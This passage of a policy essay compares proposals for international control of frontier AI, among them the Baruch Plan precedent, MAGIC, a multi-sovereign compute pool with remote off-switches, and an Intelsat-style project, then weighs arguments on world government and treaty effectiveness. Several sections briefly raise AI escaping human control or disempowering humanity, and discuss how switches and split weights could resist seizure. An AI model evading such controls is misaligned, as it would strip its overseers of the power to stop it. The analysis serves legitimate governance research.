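
A minimal design leaves searches, arrests and trials to each country. This protects people's rights fairly well in countries with independent courts. An American researcher could challenge the research ban as Bernstein challenged the encryption rules, and a European company could use the precedent that Kadi set. But international organisations usually have immunity in national courts, so a person harmed by an international inspector might have nobody to sue. This is a modest version of some critics' fear that a treaty body could grow into a global tyranny.

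National enforcement protects people much less where courts answer to the government. Chinese officials could accuse a critic of doing banned research, and Chinese judges would be unlikely to stop them. An international police force would not solve this, because the Chinese government would not accept one that could overrule it, and the force could commit abuses of its own. Whistleblowers are in danger under national enforcement in any country, because the police who are supposed to protect them may work for the government they have accused.

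The best arrangement would leave the use of force and criminal trials to national governments but let individuals seek help from a body outside their country. A small independent office could receive confidential reports, review sanctions against people and companies, and publish its findings when a government misused the treaty. It would need its own budget and a head whom neither the United States nor China could dismiss alone. The office couldn't free an engineer from a Chinese or American prison, but it could alert other governments to the case and arrange asylum for the engineer's family if they had got out of the country.

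## Putting frontier AI under international control

A treaty needs inspections, halts and hearings when governments and companies keep running their own frontier AI projects. Under pooled control, an international body would take over that work or hold the computers needed for it, and inspectors would only have to check that nobody else was building frontier AI. The United States proposed much the same arrangement for nuclear technology in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

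### The Baruch Plan

The plan began as a State Department report written largely by scientists and engineers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, they assumed that inspections alone could never control national nuclear programmes. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and dangerous plants. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

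Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, made it friendlier to business and harsher on violators. Private firms would keep much of the mining and refining, but the authority would own or manage every activity that could threaten world security, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech to the United Nations, explains that this would help inspectors because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be illegal, and therefore an "unambiguous danger signal".

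Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized one of the authority's plants might need only twelve months, which would leave little time for debate.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later. His plan would have banned atomic weapons and required countries to destroy existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Each country would have punished violations under its own laws, and the plan would have kept the veto. In November Stalin approved an offer of permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In December ten of the twelve members of the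 UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block Baruch's plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

The quarrel over the veto probably mattered least. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if one power broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. He was more worried about the order of the steps, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, and the United States could then have abandoned the process and kept its bombs. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington could also have revealed targets for American bombers.

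Neither government wanted an agreement enough to accept such risks. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. After the plan failed, the much weaker IAEA was established in 1957. The plan also shows how quickly a shock can change what governments will propose. Ten months after Hiroshima, the United States officially offered to give up its most powerful weapon, though on terms that favoured it.

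### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the AI monopoly introduced earlier, in which only an international consortium could train models above about 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would require cloud companies to block all other training runs of that size, and would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that analyse medical images, would remain legal everywhere.

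The consortium's scientists would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them easier to understand and limit. They would build stronger models only after proving that the previous ones were safe. *Taking control* argues that they could take their time because, under the global compute cap, they would have no rivals to race. Members would share the benefits, the first of which would probably be medical and other scientific discoveries from narrow systems.

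Since nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, the consortium might never get past its first step. It would then be, in effect, a worldwide halt on frontier development combined with a research laboratory, which may be what some supporters want. Companies have also released far stronger models since 2023. A consortium founded now would have to start with those models or spend its first years studying systems weaker than those the public already uses.

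Hausenloy and colleagues want the laboratory to be among the most secure places on Earth. They would cut its computers off from the internet, let scientists see only their own part of the work, and threaten leakers with prison. As evidence that a large project can keep secrets, they cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed information from that project to the Soviet Union, which weakens the example.

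Any country could join the ban and receive the benefits, but only vetted scientists would see the most sensitive research. The proposal has no voting rule and deliberately does not address how to persuade governments to accept the ban. Someone would still have to decide when a model was safe enough for work on the next one to begin, and governments would fight hardest over who held that power.

### Shared computers with several off switches

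The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, focuses much more on who can stop the work. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute into a few sites far from cities, starting with existing large data centres. It would supervise all AI research above a compute threshold and lower the threshold as algorithms improved. The proposal builds on mutual assured AI malfunction, the regime of preventive sabotage described by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), but gives members agreed ways to halt a project before anyone resorts to missiles.

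Its institutions follow those of the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries founded in 1951. The Community's executive, the High Authority, could issue binding decisions, but needed the consent of national ministers for some of the most important ones. A parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. The AI organisation would have a similar executive, whose leaders the member states would appoint for fixed terms. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as improving defences and making AI safer. The power to stop things would be spread much more widely than the power to run them:

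| Action | Who could order it |
|---|---|
| Cut a violator off from the most advanced models | The organisation, with a fairly small share of members' votes |
| Cut it off from all advanced models | The organisation, with a larger share |
| Reduce its access to computing in general | The organisation, with broad agreement |
| Pause AI progress | A large minority of states, even if the organisation objects |
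| Switch off computers remotely | About 30% of members, or possibly more than half |
| Attack a site | Any state able to do so, as a last resort |

Suppose the organisation has 20 members with equal votes. At a threshold of 30%, any six could shut down a dangerous project, so protecting it would require 15 members not to vote for the shutdown. The chemical weapons rule makes inspections hard to block in a similar way.

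But the sites would also run AI for ordinary users, so six governments could threaten to cut off everyone's services to win an unrelated dispute. Requiring a majority would force them to find five more votes, but it would also let ten members block the shutdown of a dangerous project. Separate switches would be better, with a low threshold for stopping training and a high one for interrupting everyday use. Switches built into the chips may take years to develop, so the first versions might have to cut a site's power or network connections.

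The Coal and Steel Community is an encouraging precedent for setting up an international institution quickly. France proposed it in May 1950, six governments signed the treaty eleven months later, and its institutions began work in the summer of 1952. It is a less encouraging precedent for giving such an institution strong powers, because companies kept their mines and steelworks, and when unsold coal piled up in 1959, the ministers refused to let the High Authority impose production quotas. The members were also neighbours that shared an American ally, whereas the United States and China would each be handing over computers they consider vital to their security to an organisation that included their main rival.

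### A project with American control and a time limit

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, examines a model that requires less of the leading state. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it chose joint ownership because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a system that served developing countries. AT&T's rival plan probably would not have served those countries.

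To save time, the United States negotiated with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and left out the United Nations. They signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress authorised the project, and Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969. Members invested money and received satellite service, a share of the returns and access to the technology. In exchange for initial control, the United States promised to renegotiate the terms. The new terms took effect in 1973 and limited its share of the votes to 40%.

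MacAskill adapts this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and Taiwan would not be a founder, partly to make China more likely to join. Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project, a limit a thousand times MAGIC's. The project would eventually build superintelligence.

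| | Intelsat's interim terms | MacAskill's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Ordinary decisions | The United States can decide alone | The United States can decide alone |
| Major decisions | American votes plus 12.5%, falling to 8.5% for some decisions after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes, and six of the nine founders |
| Who does the work | COMSAT, an American company, manages it and hires contractors | One or more AI companies under contract |
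| When the terms change | Talks in 1969, new terms in 1973 | Within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner |

The other founders would have less power than the table suggests. Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could block any action against itself. Choosing when to deploy a model is also listed as a major decision, but starting a larger training run isn't. The United States could order such a run on its own unless the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, prevented it.

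The draft treaty attached to the proposal also has a gap. Later investors can buy 23% of the shares, but companies that buy them get no votes. If companies bought them all, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. Under MacAskill's summary, six founders would still have to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Germany or Japan should insist on restoring it before signing.

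The time limit may protect America's partners less than it did in 1964. Intelsat's European members accepted American control partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen their position in the later talks. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that AGI could instead widen that lead. Five years after building it, the United States might need nothing from its partners. The partners would be safer if the first treaty fixed a lower American share for the second period, or if the new terms took effect before AGI arrived.

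### Fewer projects and less racing

In the earlier example, 20 frontier projects together produced a risk of about 2% over ten years, and any one of them alone would produce a risk of 0.1%. A monopoly would therefore cut the risk to 0.1% at best, and would not reduce it at all if the single project were about 20 times as dangerous as each of the original 20. MAGIC's slow approach should make it safer than a typical company. MacAskill's project would be harder to judge, because it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

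A monopoly also saves inspectors less work than Baruch's argument suggests. An unauthorised uranium plant would have been suspicious in itself, but an AI data centre outside the consortium could be running permitted models. Under MAGIC, companies would keep many of their chips, so inspectors would still have to check what those chips were computing. Moving the chips into a few sites would help much more, because any large cluster elsewhere would then be a violation. But MIRI's draft treaty gets much of that benefit without an international laboratory, by limiting unmonitored chips.

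Pooling does more to reduce racing if the rivals join. Companies inside the project would no longer lose customers by stopping to run safety tests, and governments would not have to guess how far ahead the others were. A project without China would end the race among American companies and their allies but might intensify the race with China. MacAskill hopes that a larger lead would let the project pause for a few months at the most dangerous points, but China would see that lead as a threat.

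MacAskill proposes rewarding countries outside the project if they don't train frontier models without permission. They would divide 10% of the project's shares, be able to buy access to its AI, and receive promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The shares could be worth a lot if AGI made the project rich, but the promises would be hard to enforce against whoever controlled superintelligence. Forethought itself thinks the first AGI project could become a de facto world government.

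### Theft and seizure

Having fewer sites gives thieves fewer targets. If 20 companies each had a 5% chance per year of having a model stolen, the chance of at least one theft each year would be 64%. A single laboratory with the same defences would face a 5% chance, although every intelligence agency excluded from it would concentrate on that one target. A successful theft would also do more damage, because the thief would have one of only two copies of the world's most advanced AI.

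MacAskill would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. This protects a stored model well but is less effective when the model is in use, because the chips running it need to read the weights.

The host government could also take the site by force. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Neither power could easily claim the laboratory there, but Singapore could not defend it against either. Baruch thought the world might have up to twelve months to respond after a government seized a nuclear plant. A government that seized 100,000 H100s could match the largest known training runs in about twelve days. If it also captured a finished model, it could start using it immediately.

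For this reason, the two later proposals rely on switches that other members could operate from outside. MacAskill would put half of the data centres in the United States and give every founding country's leader access to the switches. The United States could still try to disconnect them before taking over, so the chips should stop working unless they regularly receive permission from several founders. Hackers could attack a permission system too, but a mistaken shutdown would do much less harm than a successful seizure.

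### Competing approaches to safety

A single laboratory might choose the wrong approach to safety and have nobody to correct it. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a greater variety of research groups would probably make faster progress. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each free to choose its own scientific direction. If each laboratory had an independent 20% chance of finding a method that worked, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of eight would succeed. Shared funding and assumptions would reduce this advantage, and eight laboratories would be harder to guard than one.

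They also argue that competition suppresses the most important approaches to AI, because safer systems may be slower or less useful and a company that builds them loses business to one that doesn't. A public consortium could keep funding such work for years. This is a good argument for removing commercial pressure, but removing it doesn't require everyone to work in one place under one director.

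The body that builds frontier AI should not also certify it as safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely because of that conflict. An AI consortium would face the same conflict, because its budget and prestige would depend on building the next model, and more would be at stake. MAGIC allows for a separate auditing body but doesn't require one. A treaty that creates an international laboratory should also create an independent inspectorate with the power to stop the laboratory's training runs.

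### Who would run it, and why a leader would join

In 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser predicted that any international atomic authority would "in reality, probably" be American. China could make the same objection to an AI project in which the United States held 52% of the votes. The United States would not accept an equal vote for every country, since *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that it controls about 75% of the world's AI compute. The Multi-Sovereign strategy would eventually divide compute partly according to population and need. That would attract India and much of Africa, but the United States would have to give up most of its advantage.

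Some differences from 1946 make the problem harder. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. The American government also owned its nuclear programme, whereas private companies own nearly all frontier AI. The government would have to buy, regulate or seize their projects before it could share them. MacAskill proposes making this easier by hiring the companies as contractors and letting them buy shares.

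The United States depends on allies more than it did when it built satellites, because it can't make the best chips without Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Partners could offer secure supplies, money and talented researchers, and threaten to withhold them if the United States went ahead alone. The *Blueprint* proposes adding to this leverage with a joint frontier project among countries other than the two leaders. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a US-led partnership of governments and companies alongside an inspection agency. This partnership would require less of the United States, but China would still have its own project.

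MacAskill expects governments to make such large concessions more readily if they believe AI could soon improve itself very rapidly. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. Sharing costs would then be one of the main attractions, but American companies have so far raised the money without foreign governments.

The Multi-Sovereign strategy relies more on pressure. France, Britain and other European states would announce in advance that they regard an uncontrolled AGI project as a threat to their survival. They would begin with measures such as trade restrictions and, if those failed, might eventually attack data centres, including American ones. The early warnings are meant to persuade the United States to negotiate long before then. But they would only work if the United States believed them, and if it did, it might hide and defend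 its data centres instead of sharing them. The proposal says it is uncertain whether this approach would do more good than harm.

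## Arguments for and against world government

A world government would have authority over future dangerous technologies as well as AI, while an international AI project would have authority only over AI. Supporters think humanity may need that general power to survive its own inventions, while critics fear that nobody could ever remove a government that had it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Technologies cannot be uninvented, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than care.

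A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom's main example supposes that anyone could instead make one from a battery, some metal and some glass. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be at least 8,000 bombers. If police stopped 99% of them, the other 80 could still each destroy a city. If the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, even a 99.99% chance of stopping each of the 8,000 would leave a 55% chance that somebody succeeded.

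Three features of today's world would leave it exposed to such a technology. States can't watch people closely enough to prevent almost all serious crime. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People and governments also have such varied motives that some would cause devastation for profit or security, and a few for its own sake. Bostrom calls this combination the semi-anarchic default condition. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves that condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

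Bostrom considers four ways to prevent the devastation of civilisation and thinks two of them hold limited promise. Stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe, although slowing the most dangerous work would help. Changing people's motives would achieve surprisingly little. Suppose that devastating civilisation might take anywhere from one to 8,000 attackers, and that the number required is equally likely to fall within any of the roughly thirteen doublings in that range. Halving the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would then prevent devastation in only about one case in thirteen, or 8%, which fits Bostrom's estimate of 5% to 10%.

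That leaves policing good enough to stop almost anyone and global governance strong enough to bind any state. The remedy depends on the danger:

| Danger | Bostrom's example | What might stabilise the world |
|---|---|---|
| A few individuals can destroy a great deal | Easy nuclear bombs | Preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Global governance |
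| Many people each gain by doing slight harm | Much worse global warming | Global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |
| A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution, and a way to hold back the less cautious |

Bostrom imagines an extreme form of policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would scan the recordings for suspicious acts, and officers would decide whether to intervene. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. A global authority might have to force reluctant states to install something similar, because a single unwatched country could endanger everyone. Such systems would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days, so in some cases they would have to exist before anyone knew which danger they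 would guard against.

Bostrom describes the argument as a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, but he does not recommend them. The argument's strength depends on how likely his hypothesis is. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

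For AI, the argument currently supports something less than world government. Bostrom cites the race to superintelligence as a case where powerful actors have incentives to take a dangerous risk. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a treaty can focus on a few governments and companies without putting everyone under surveillance, at least until ordinary computers can train dangerous models. Bostrom also wants global governance only where a failure to cooperate would devastate civilisation, and a council with binding powers over AI alone could meet that need.

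His argument also gives no reason to prefer a democratic world government. He observes that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would, in theory, meet the need just as well.

### Liberal replies

The physicist Michael Nielsen shares much of Bostrom's worry. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands. Fire would be unknown there until chemists learned to start one, and that first fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen hasn't worked out the chemistry in detail, but a civilisation could plausibly be unaware of such a danger until it knew enough to cause it.

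Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's view with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that no technology is likely to make the end of civilisation almost inevitable, even under today's institutions. Nielsen believed this for most of his life and now doubts it, but he still thinks Bostrom's remedy is worth considering only if the world is very likely to be vulnerable and a catastrophic technology is close. He would rather keep liberal institutions, including markets, and change what they reward, perhaps with a tax on dangerous AI.

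Nielsen also asks whether surveillance could be designed to detect catastrophic projects while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. He is encouraged by how much room there is to improve existing systems, most of which have little outside oversight and seldom divide the work among bodies with different motives. He adds that Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency have done less harm to individuals than he would have predicted in 2000. That is weak evidence about a world government, because companies don't run prisons and the agency answers to courts and elected politicians. Inspecting chips is a more promising use of the idea, since inspectors could learn whether a data centre broke the rules without recording anybody's private life.

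*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay defending political liberty and rapid technological progress, challenges Bostrom more directly. It points out that one invention can make another less dangerous, as vaccines and protective equipment can for an engineered virus. If every black ball has such an antidote, faster research shortens the time between the two. For example, if a danger would arrive in year 10 and its antidote in year 15, doubling the speed of research would move them to years 5 and 7½, cutting the period of exposure from five years to two and a half.

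This helps only if civilisation can survive the exposed period. If the first uncontrolled superintelligence could disempower humanity within months, a method of control that arrived two and a half years later would be useless. An antidote must also be distributed after it is discovered. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, while doctors may need to vaccinate billions of people.

The essay's case against a world state is stronger. Governments have carried out many of history's deadliest massacres within their own borders. A state that had to prevent dangerous inventions forever would also have to keep itself in power forever, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and develop the best weapons and surveillance AI. A government with the power to solve a problem also may not use it. Many governments subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming although they have full authority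 to stop.

But the essay overstates Bostrom's position by treating universal surveillance as his plan and suggesting that even a slight chance of a vulnerable world would require it. It accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear technology, and that similar measures might limit the most obvious risks without a global state. However, it doubts that governments would regulate AI well. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is sceptical of the premise that technology is making the world more vulnerable, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

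### Would it lower the risk of extinction?

Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that global institutions would make extinction less likely. Their "world system of governance" could be anything from a close union of sovereign states to a single world state, as long as it makes war much rarer, has an accepted authority to settle disputes, and makes cooperation much easier.

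They expect it to help in three ways. First, great powers would be less likely to fight, and only a war between great powers is likely to involve enough nuclear or biological weapons to threaten extinction. Second, less rivalry would reduce reckless weapons research, such as the Soviet bioweapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox and which accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Third, a common authority could stop countries from leaving the cost of prevention to others, and free some of the $2.4 trillion that governments spent on their militaries in 2023. For AI, Jebari and Adler expect a weaker arms race and better global regulation.

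The philosopher David Thorstad had objected that the United States already has an incentive to protect its own citizens, who are 4.2% of humanity, so a world government's incentive would be only about 20 times stronger. Jebari and Adler answer that most of the benefit would come from removing the rivalry between states, whatever the world government's own incentives. This is a good reply, because two governments can both want to avoid a catastrophe and still race towards it.

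Jebari and Adler's conclusion that a world system would reduce the risk from war follows partly from their definition, which requires such a system to make war rarer. An actual world government might not do so, since civil wars can be as deadly as wars between states. It could also build a dangerous AI by mistake, even without pressure from a rival, and nobody outside it could stop it. Jebari and Adler don't estimate how large the reduction in risk would be.

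Delay is the main obstacle to relying on such a system for AI. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a one-in-six chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that rate continued, the risk over 1,000 years would be 84%. A world system that started today and cut the rate tenfold would reduce this to about 15%. If the system took two centuries to arrive, the thousand-year risk would be 39%, and most of that risk would come before the system started.

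The political scientist Alexander Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge in roughly two centuries. Jebari and Adler also expect it to take centuries, not millennia, partly because world trade grew from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. The political scientist John Mearsheimer doubts that it will happen at all. He thinks that states will not peacefully submit to institutions that serve the strongest among them, and that oceans make it too hard for one power to conquer the rest. Jebari and Adler reply that drones, cyberattacks and nuclear-powered fleets have made oceans less of a barrier. Even if they are right, a treaty on AI is needed before a world state could emerge.

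### Permanent totalitarianism

Few people would call a world safe if everyone survived but lived under a lasting dictatorship. The economist Bryan Caplan gave the core of his argument about this danger on the economics website Econlib in 2005, and later published a book chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008).

A totalitarian regime can last only if each new set of leaders is as committed to it as the last. While freer countries exist, the regime has to learn from them to keep up, and its future leaders may discover that people live better there. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, had travelled in the West before he loosened the Soviet system in the 1980s. A totalitarian world government would have no freer rivals, so it would face neither pressure. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession the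 main technological one. Advanced AI might solve it, since a ruler could replace doubting officials and soldiers with machines that would keep obeying.

Caplan (Econlib, 2008) estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. He admits that this involves guesswork. The estimate includes futures in which no world government ever forms, so the risk if one does form must be higher. If the chance of a world government forming in that period is 80%, the estimate implies about a 6% chance that it would become a lasting tyranny, and if the chance of one forming is only 20%, the implied risk rises to 25%.

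80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives reasons to think a stable totalitarian regime would be hard to establish. It would first have to gain control of much of the world, by conquest or by capturing a great power or a world government, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and political change. But if states had already created a world government with a monopoly on force, whoever captured it would gain that control at once and face little outside competition.

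A world government's less extreme failures would also be harder to correct. According to the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, people who suffered under a world government's policies could not escape by moving to another country, and voters would know even less about their government than they do now. The institute supports globalisation and believes the world can solve its problems without a world government.

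A drafter who fears extinction from AI might still accept some risk of tyranny, but only if a weaker institution couldn't provide similar protection. A treaty that leaves countries their own armies, courts and elections would give an aspiring world dictator much less power to seize than a world government would.

### Restraint without a ruler

In 1947 the political writer James Burnham argued that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire that alone controlled them. Neither has happened in almost eighty years, which counts against his prediction, but luck may have played a part. Bostrom cites an estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but also cites scholars who think such a war was always very unlikely.

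Jebari and Adler describe the political scientist Daniel Deudney's alternative to Burnham's empire. States would form a union to restrain one another without putting a ruler above themselves. They would take the most destructive weapons out of immediate use, keep them under separate control and make them slower to use. Several independent authorities would have to agree before anyone could use them. Even the strongest states would depend on the union for their security, but there would be no central arsenal for a tyrant to seize. Deudney thinks the arrangement could be stable as long as Earth is the only place with political powers of its own.

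Several AI proposals have features of this kind. The MIRI draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a monitored training run. Other plans would divide a model's weights among governments or let several countries switch off a data centre. Limits on the connections between chips would slow a government that tried to use permitted computing for secret training.

Mutual restraint between states would be much less reliable once superintelligence existed. Guards can detect a stolen warhead by counting, but this wouldn't reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The AI itself also might not stay under anyone's control. States would therefore have to begin restraining one another before anyone could build superintelligence.

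### A world government nobody planned

A fast enough intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, could produce a world government without anyone voting for it. Forethought's January 2026 note begins with a project that builds AGI and can control it. The most obvious arrangement would give the governing board the final say over how the AGI and later systems behave. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The board could choose to share this power, but nobody could force it to.

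A private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its own government could take it over first. A national project would be harder to stop, although other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they received a copy of the model. A group of governments would be harder still to stop, because it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. Forethought nevertheless prefers a group, because the other members could oppose one that became authoritarian.

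| Recommendation | Reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A coalition of democracies runs the project | It is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single government, and more acceptable to the United States than a vote of all humanity | Most of humanity, including China, would have no vote |
| Each member has a fixed share of votes, larger for some than for others | Otherwise a country could gain power by creating digital citizens, or a tiny state could have the same vote as a huge one | The shares would become unfair as populations changed |
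| The first arrangement is temporary | People could design a better one later, with AI's help | Those in power might refuse to give it up |
| Outsiders receive benefits and promises that the project will respect their sovereignty | Frightened outsiders might steal the weights or attack | Outsiders could hardly enforce the promises |

Forethought argues that a coalition might be enough by comparing how many people would be represented. Replacing one dictator with 100 million voters multiplies that number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions of voters to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. This is a reasonable argument that avoiding dictatorship should be the first priority, but it would not reassure the billions left out, whose governments would have the strongest reasons to sabotage the project.

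Forethought also worries that a global electorate might choose authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. The survey was about national government, so it can't show how people would vote in a global election. And 31% is still a large minority for a coalition meant to prevent dictatorship.

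These recommendations are tentative. Forethought calls an intelligence explosion fairly likely but doesn't estimate how likely one is to lead to world government. Progress might instead be slow, rivals might catch up, or AI might escape human control. The note covers only what becomes more desirable if the world-government scenario is a real possibility, and leaves out other reasons for and against an international project.

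The winner of an unchecked AI race might end up ruling the world, so rejecting a strict treaty might not prevent the global rule that some fear it would lead to.

### What the public thinks

Supporters and opponents of world government often assume that the public would reject it. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, tested this assumption by surveying more than 42,000 people between 2017 and 2021 in 17 countries, which together contain 54% of the world's population. Each person read a randomly assigned description of a world government and answered on a six-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The scale had no neutral option, but people could skip the question.

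One description of a world government gave no details. Another specified a democratic government, with free elections or other ways for citizens to take part. A third gave the government "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, and left other issues to national governments. The researchers also combined the second and third descriptions, and in 2021 they added versions about COVID-19.

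| Type of world government | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic, and limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

On average, with each country weighted equally, support rose by about 20 percentage points when people learned that the government would be democratic or have limited powers. Learning both raised support only slightly more. The COVID-19 figures are not directly comparable with the others, because they come from only ten countries, not including the United States or Russia.

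People in populous, poorer, weaker and less free countries tended to be more supportive of world government. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that some hope it would bring them more freedom or influence. If so, support in less free countries doesn't necessarily mean that people want the authoritarian global rule that Forethought fears.

Public opinion differed between the two countries that matter most for an AI treaty. In China, 71% supported a democratic world government limited to global issues, though only 6% did so strongly. In the United States, 55% opposed it, and 70% opposed a world government described without details. No version won majority support among Americans, and 31% of those surveyed did not answer the question. The experiment did not test support for an AI treaty, since participants read nothing about AI, inspections of military sites or the use of force against violators. Americans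 may also object more to the name "world government" than to its powers, since majorities of them in other surveys favoured a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global problems.

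## Testing the designs on the same four cases

Public support could help governments sign a treaty, but we can't judge from it whether the treaty would work. The record of existing treaties offers some guidance, and it is discouraging.

### What treaties have achieved

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) of studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, describes the work in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. The final analysis covered 53 treaties.

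Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. For example, the studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) suggests that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

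Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by a few countries also tended to do better than those negotiated by many.

This weakens the case for a minimal design that offers little beyond shared information, and for an agency that can inspect but not punish. But oversight of a human rights treaty usually means a committee reads governments' reports, which is very different from sending inspectors to count chips. The review also left out treaties between two countries, such as START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which are the closest models for an American-Chinese agreement.

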